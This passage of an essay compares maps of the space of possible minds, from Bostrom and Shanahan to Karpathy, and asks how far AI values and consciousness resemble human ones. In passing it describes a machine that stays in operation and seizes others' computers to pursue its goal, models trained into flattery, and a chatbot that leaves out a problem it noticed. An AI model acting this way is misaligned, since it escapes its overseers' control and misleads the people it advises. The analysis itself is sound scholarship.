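### Why human values cannot be assumed

The weaker claim is that we cannot assume an intelligent machine will have human values. We can make this claim without knowing what share of possible minds have those values. Similarly, a pharmacist can refuse to assume that a new compound is safe without knowing what share of all possible compounds is poisonous. The pharmacist only needs to know that some are, and that newness is no evidence of safety.

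Bostrom makes the best case for this claim. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This skill is neutral between goals, just as a route planner will find the fastest way to a hospital for an ambulance driver or for somebody who wants to rob the pharmacy there. Sloman's architectures also separate the mechanisms that generate motives from those that make plans, so a designer could replace the motive generators and keep the planners.

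AI risk writers next argue that human values have particular causes. LessWrong's *Mind design space* points out that we can safely guess that a stranger has emotions, senses and a language, because these result from evolution in an environment our ancestors shared. Bostrom adds that even an alien would probably have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. He imagines one whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

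So if a machine has human values, something other than its intelligence must explain them. Bostrom describes several ways to predict what a very intelligent machine would want. If its designers succeeded in giving it a certain goal, one can expect it to pursue that goal. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. One can also work out what would be useful for almost any goal, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Minsky had used a similar argument to predict that aliens would economise. But even a machine that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to acquire resources, for instance by taking over other people's computers, so having such aims does not make a machine's values human.

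Bostrom explained in a footnote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a machine some chosen goal might still be hard in practice. He also allowed for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions resemble the dependencies between Sloman's dimensions. Sloman would presumably have objected to putting intelligence on a single axis, but the thesis remains plausible when restated for each ability separately.

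Bostrom's thesis is compatible with every actual AI having thoroughly human values. To argue that this is unlikely, he also had to claim that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That guess about engineering looks less secure now than it did in 2012. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which is a partial form of the inheritance he described. These models can discuss human moral ideas in detail, and nobody has an obvious way to train one to care only about pi.

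A system can understand a value without having it, just as a detective can understand a murderer's motives without sharing them. In Sloman's terms, a system can represent a motive that has no tendency to produce its actions. Training on human writing is therefore a reason to expect some likeness to people, but one would have to examine a particular model to find out how far the likeness goes.

More recent writing on AI risk recommends this kind of examination. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects both the picture of an AI that hates people and the picture of one that merely misunderstands its instructions. It recommends looking at how an AI is made and how it behaves, and predicts that training will produce something much more likely to be indifferent to humanity. This prediction is far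 stronger than the claim that human values cannot be assumed, but because it concerns the effects of training, evidence from actual systems can count for or against it.

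## Maps of minds in later work on consciousness and AI

While writers on AI risk stressed the size of the space of possible minds, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London tried to describe its structure, as Sloman had asked. He used the phrase "space of possible minds" in the subtitle of a 2010 book on consciousness, and in *Satori before Singularity* (2012) he credited Sloman with first describing the challenge. In "Conscious Exotica", an essay in the online magazine *Aeon* (October 2016), he begins with Sloman's invitation and responds with a diagram. Such a diagram needs axes, but Ball remarked in a summary of his book for the Next Big Idea Club that nobody yet knows what the coordinates are.

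### Shanahan's diagram

Shanahan chose two axes, capacity for consciousness and human-likeness of behaviour. In the version in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), capacity for consciousness increases from left to right and human-likeness from bottom to top. A brick is in the bottom left corner because it has neither. Human beings are at the top right, and the bee, the octopus and the cat are in between. A robot that behaved exactly like a person but wasn't conscious would be in the top left corner.

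The bottom right is for conscious beings that are nothing like us. Shanahan argued that this region is empty and called it the void of inscrutability. He imagined an entity whose behaviour is as complex as a human society's but makes no sense to anybody. It is tempting to think that this entity either is conscious in some way we can't detect, which would put it in the void, or isn't conscious at all, which would put it with the brick.

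Shanahan thought it was a mistake to see these as two possibilities. He followed the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that a word for a purely private sensation could have no use, because nobody else could tell whether the speaker was using it correctly. In Shanahan's view, "conscious" and related words get their meaning from how people use them about beings they share a world with, so the words don't apply to something nobody can understand. He therefore placed the entity with the brick on the map, although the two would be far apart on a third axis for complexity.

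On this view, something can be a candidate for consciousness only if people could, at least in principle, "engineer an encounter" with it. Encountering an octopus takes little more than diving equipment. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) describes how the British Parliament came to recognise octopuses as sentient in 2022, after a report found with high confidence that they met seven of its eight criteria. People changed their minds because of what they learnt about the animals' behaviour and nervous systems, without having to experience what an octopus experiences.

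A harder case is a white cube that astronauts find on the Moon. It does nothing except give off an unusual pattern of heat, so at first it seems to belong with the brick. Scientists discover that the heat comes from two computations, one that simulates a world of objects and another that controls a body in that world. Engineers find a way to add a second body, which they control, so they can meet whatever lives there. The cube's inhabitant is now a candidate for consciousness, like the octopus.

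However, the discovery changed nothing inside the cube. Shanahan can reply that an encounter was always possible in principle, so the inhabitant was always a candidate. But that would mean the cube had a place on the diagram that nobody could know before the discovery, which is close to the kind of hidden fact he wanted to avoid.

Other philosophers accept that there may be such facts. In *AI and Consciousness*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we may soon build systems that are conscious according to some leading theories but not others, without knowing which theories are right. He reports a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% by 2100. The respondents presumably thought they were predicting a fact about machines rather than a change in how people would use the word "conscious".

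### What two axes hide

In a 2018 conversation with the website Edge, Shanahan, like Sloman, treated consciousness as several capacities that could exist separately. An AI might be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer, and such a system has no obvious place on a single axis of consciousness.

In 2020, Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed five dimensions of animal consciousness, in work that Shanahan cites: the richness of perception, the richness of good and bad feelings, integration at one time, integration across time, and self-consciousness. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, so an octopus may be less integrated at any one moment than a cat. But it can taste with its suckers, and its perception may be richer in some ways. If so, ranking the two animals requires weighting the dimensions, as does ranking two minds with different strengths in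 navigation and language.

The other axis, likeness to humans, has a similar problem, because something can resemble people in some respects and not in others. The resemblance also depends on which people it is compared with. In a BLDGBLOG response to the 2016 essay, the architecture writer Geoff Manaugh complained that such discussions tend to treat the manners of educated, middle-class Westerners as the mark of consciousness.

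Neither axis records architecture. Two birds that found their seeds equally well, one using a map and the other a set of snapshots, could occupy the same point. Shanahan didn't claim that the axes recorded architecture, and by 2025 he described the diagram as "obviously philosophically problematic" and its purpose as purely rhetorical. It is meant to make readers doubt that consciousness could be completely hidden, and it does this better than it describes how minds differ.

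### How language models changed Shanahan's account

In 2018 Shanahan thought nobody was close to building an AI to which the question of consciousness applied. He had watched a DeepMind program learn the video game *Space Invaders*. It played badly for hours before it became very good, and he concluded that it had no real understanding of the game's objects and rules.

Language models then became good at conversation without the bodies or shared surroundings through which people learn to talk. Shevlin (2025) describes in *Behaviourism's Revenge* how AI went within about a decade from powerful but very un-humanlike tools to systems that capture much of the complexity of human behaviour. A chatbot's conversation would place it near the top of Shanahan's diagram, but it is built less like us than a bee is.

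In 2025 Shanahan dropped "of behaviour" from the vertical axis's label, leaving "human-likeness". He judged chatbots more exotic than the bee, the octopus or the cat, despite their skill with language, and put them at the edge of the void. The new label avoids the conflict between behaviour and construction but leaves open how much each should count towards human-likeness.

His view of what we can say about chatbots also shifted. In 2024 he argued that a simple chatbot isn't a candidate for consciousness because it has no body, so nobody can encounter it, even in principle. A robot controlled by a language model could be a candidate, and so could a character in a virtual world. In 2025 he gave more weight to the counterargument that people in every culture have talked about ghosts, angels and gods, so talking about a mind without a body may not stretch the language so far. He tried to work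 out what such a mind might be like, but he offered the result as "poetic truth", not a literal description.

Such a mind's relation to time would be one of the strangest things about it. A mouse running from a cat can't pause, but a chatbot produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and its computer could stop for a year between two words without changing the answer.

It is also unclear what should be placed on the map as the mind. When a chatbot writes "I", the word could refer to the trained model, to the process running on the company's computers, or to one conversation among thousands. In 2023, Shanahan and two colleagues gave a further reason for doubt, using the example of a guessing game. A person chooses an object at the start and answers questions about it, but a chatbot may not have settled on any object. If the user asks for the final answer again, it may name a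 different object that also fits all its earlier answers. They suggested that a chatbot similarly plays many possible characters at once, and the conversation gradually narrows them down. A mapmaker could give the model one point or give each character its own, and the diagram provides no reason to prefer either.

Shanahan limited the 2025 paper to chatbots like those of early 2024, without tools or memory of earlier conversations. Many later products have both. He had already argued that a system able to check its statements against the world can more reasonably be said to have beliefs, so such a system might also belong at a different place on the diagram.

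Comsa (2026) argues that nobody can currently settle whether AI is conscious, because there is no generally accepted theory of consciousness. She recommends studying when people perceive AI as conscious instead. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner mapped how people perceive minds by asking about 2,400 people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. Most of the variation in the answers fell along two dimensions, experience (such as feeling pain or hunger) and agency (such as planning and self-control). People rated babies high in experience and low in agency, and God the other way round. Such a map can accurately describe what people believe about minds even if those beliefs are wrong.

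### Rosenbloom's levels of intelligence

Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, cites Sloman's 1984 paper among earlier work on the subject but starts from definitions instead of examples. ("Explorting" combines exploring and exploiting.) He defines three levels of intelligence:

- Immediate intelligence is the ability to choose the best action given one's present sensations, memories and goals.
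- Cumulative intelligence adds learning throughout life.
- Full-spectrum intelligence adds ten more features. The agent must also be situated in an environment, aware, able to imagine possible futures, general, capable of feeling, purposeful, linguistic, collaborative, socialised and educated.

The intelligence space consists of these levels and everything that approximates them. Rosenbloom admits that the space may be skewed, because he based the top level largely on human intelligence. The 1984 list has the same bias.

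His most detailed placement is of a basic language model, one that only predicts the next word.

| Feature | Rosenbloom's judgement | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate intelligence | Yes, for one goal | It chooses the most probable next word |
| Lifelong learning | Approximate | It learns a great deal, but only before use |
| Generality | Very good approximation | It can do more kinds of task than most people, but fails at some that people find easy |
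| Imagining futures | Approximate | What it has learnt allows this to a limited extent |
| Awareness | Very minimal | It has models of things but no grasp of what they mean |
| Feelings and purposes | No | Nothing "truly matters" to it |

Rosenbloom relies on the last judgement to deny that such systems can be inventors or artists. But he concedes that he can't say exactly what "truly matters" means or how it might apply to a machine, so readers who disagree with him have no way to test his judgement.

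The placement also undermines the order of the levels. Full-spectrum intelligence includes cumulative intelligence, which suggests that minds reach the levels in order. But the language model comes closer to generality, which the top level requires, than to the lifelong learning that defines the middle level. If approximations count, the space of possible minds has branches, much as Sloman expected.

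Rosenbloom defines architecture, but his levels mainly describe what a system can do. For a language model, he counts the network's fixed structure and its procedures for learning and prediction as the architecture, and the weights set by training as memories. By this definition, two initially identical networks would still have the same architecture after one was trained on French law and the other on chess games. Sloman used "architecture" to mean the organisation of a virtual machine, so he could have said that the two networks had different architectures if training had organised them differently inside.

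Rosenbloom found the basic model superhuman only in breadth, and weak in reasoning and foresight. He left out reinforcement learning and other additions, and warned that they might alter his analysis significantly. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, which has added much of the depth that the basic model lacked. His placement still describes one component of current systems but underrates the systems as a whole.

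### Hernández-Orallo's tasks and abilities

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, set out to compare minds by measuring their cognitive abilities. In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), he called this "universal psychometrics", covering a "machine kingdom" that includes animals, people, computers and combinations of them.

His basic unit was the task, and he measured an ability over a whole class of tasks of increasing difficulty. He defined difficulty without reference to human beings, using the effort of finding a solution. A task's difficulty is the smallest total, over all acceptable solutions, of the solution's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run. If the best solution is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, the difficulty is 20 + 10 = 30. A search that tried short, fast programs first would need roughly 2^30, or about a billion,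 steps to find it. The length still depends on the choice of reference machine, as it does in universal intelligence, but he kept the results at each difficulty separate instead of adding them into one sum.

In a 2021 paper, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed measuring a system's generality separately from its capability. The more sharply a system's success rate falls as difficulty increases, the more general it is, because it can do nearly everything up to its limit. Suppose two systems take memory tests at five levels of difficulty. The first always succeeds at the three easiest levels and always fails at the other two. The second succeeds 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30% of the time. Both total 3 out of 5, so they have the same capability on this measure. But the first is more general, and a user can rely on it for any easy task, while the second sometimes fails at the easiest level and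 sometimes succeeds at the hardest.

Language models have tended to resemble the second system. In 2024 Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that larger and more heavily trained models solved harder problems than earlier ones but still made some mistakes, however easy the problems were.

Comparisons between species also need to account for practice. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed a young chimpanzee called Ayumu five numerals for about a fifth of a second, then covered them. He touched their positions in the right order about 80% of the time, while university students managed about 40%. Two years later, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that people could match him after enough practice. So the curve for human beings depends on practice, and a fair map must state how much practice each species has had.

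The approach has produced useful predictions. In 2025 Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated test questions on 18 scales, by how much of each ability or kind of knowledge they required. By comparing these demands with a model's profile, they could predict whether the model would answer an unfamiliar question correctly. For some leading models of the day, these predictions were right about 88% of the time. A single overall score could not have shown which questions a model would fail. However, the profiles do not show how a model reaches its answers.

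### Karpathy's pressures

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, compared minds by what had shaped them. In *The space of minds*, which doesn't mention Sloman, he described animal intelligence as a single point or small cloud in a large space, because all animals come from evolution. Evolution favoured drives for survival, status and reproduction, emotions such as fear and anger, and, in social animals, a great deal of brainpower for dealing with others.

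Language models developed under different pressures. Most of their training rewards imitation of human text, and later training rewards success on sets of problems. Companies also test versions on users and keep those that people return to most. Karpathy expected these pressures to produce a talent for imitating almost anyone, a habit of guessing what a task's designers want, and flattery. He also expected uneven abilities, because a model can stay in use even if it fails to count the letters in a word, whereas an animal that fails at any important task may die.

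In an interview the month before, which Willison (2025) quotes, he called these systems "ghosts or spirits" that start from a different point in the space. He thought developers could and should make them somewhat more like animals.

The prediction about flattery has some support. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company said a new training signal based on users' ratings may have contributed.

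Karpathy went further and wrote that a model "deeply craves" approval, which doesn't follow from the selection pressure. Evolution selected kittens that practised hunting, but a kitten may chase string without wanting practice. Similarly, training for approval could produce a model that wants approval, or one that simply tends to flatter. Only examining the model could show whether it wants approval.

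Treating all animals as one small cloud also hides most of the differences that interested Sloman. Bees and octopuses, for example, both come from natural selection but have very different nervous systems. Karpathy's map is closer to Sloman's niche space than to his design space because it describes the demands on a mind, which several designs might meet.

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has proposed an even wider range of minds. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, he described people and today's AIs as "just two data points" on a spectrum that will also include hybrids of cells and technology. Elsewhere he has proposed comparing minds by how far their goals extend in space and time. A bacterium seeks sugar a short distance away, while a person may work for a result on another continent after their death. This comparison applies to anything with goals, whatever it is made of,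 but it doesn't describe the mechanisms that pursue them.

### Comparing the maps

| Map | What it compares | Does it record architecture? | Cites Sloman's 1984 paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanahan | Consciousness and human-likeness | No | Yes |
| Rosenbloom | Levels of intelligence and approximations to them | Partly | Yes |
| Hernández-Orallo | Success at tasks of increasing difficulty | No | Not confirmed |
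| Karpathy | Pressures that shape a mind | Only in passing | No |
| Levin | A spectrum of intelligent beings | No | Not confirmed |

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her plan for a restaurant, and the plan leaves out the rent. Someone who knows only how the chatbot usually behaves might expect it to mention the problem gently, as a tactful adviser would. This is often a good guess, because the chatbot learnt from human writing. The guess is least reliable in situations where the chatbot is unlike people, and its past behaviour alone may not reveal which situations those are.

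A profile of the chatbot's abilities could show that it finds nine out of ten errors of this kind. That would be better evidence that it can find the missing rent, but it would not show whether the chatbot will risk disappointing her.

Karpathy's approach suggests that a chatbot trained on users' approval will praise their plans, a danger that a test of ability would miss. But the developer may also have trained the chatbot to be honest, and a list of training pressures doesn't show which had the most effect on its behavior.

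If the chatbot praises the plan, it may have failed to detect the missing rent, or it may have detected it and left it out of the answer. These failures look the same to the woman but need different remedies. Researchers can tell them apart only by examining what happens inside the system, for instance whether its internal activity represents the missing rent before it answers. Sloman wanted a map of architectures to address this sort of question. A diagram of the network's layers would not be enough, because the same layers could produce either failure.

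How closely the chatbot resembles a person also depends on the level of description. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of the use of language models in linguistics, discusses the comparison using David Marr's three levels: the task a system performs, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. One critic, Philip Resnik, doubts that the models tell us much about people at any of these levels. The reply cites recent work in which details of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, turned out to be closer than expected to theories of human working memory in reading. It also concedes that although models and people could converge, they might not. The chatbot might therefore give the woman the same advice as a human accountant, by a partly similar procedure, on hardware that has almost nothing in common with a brain.
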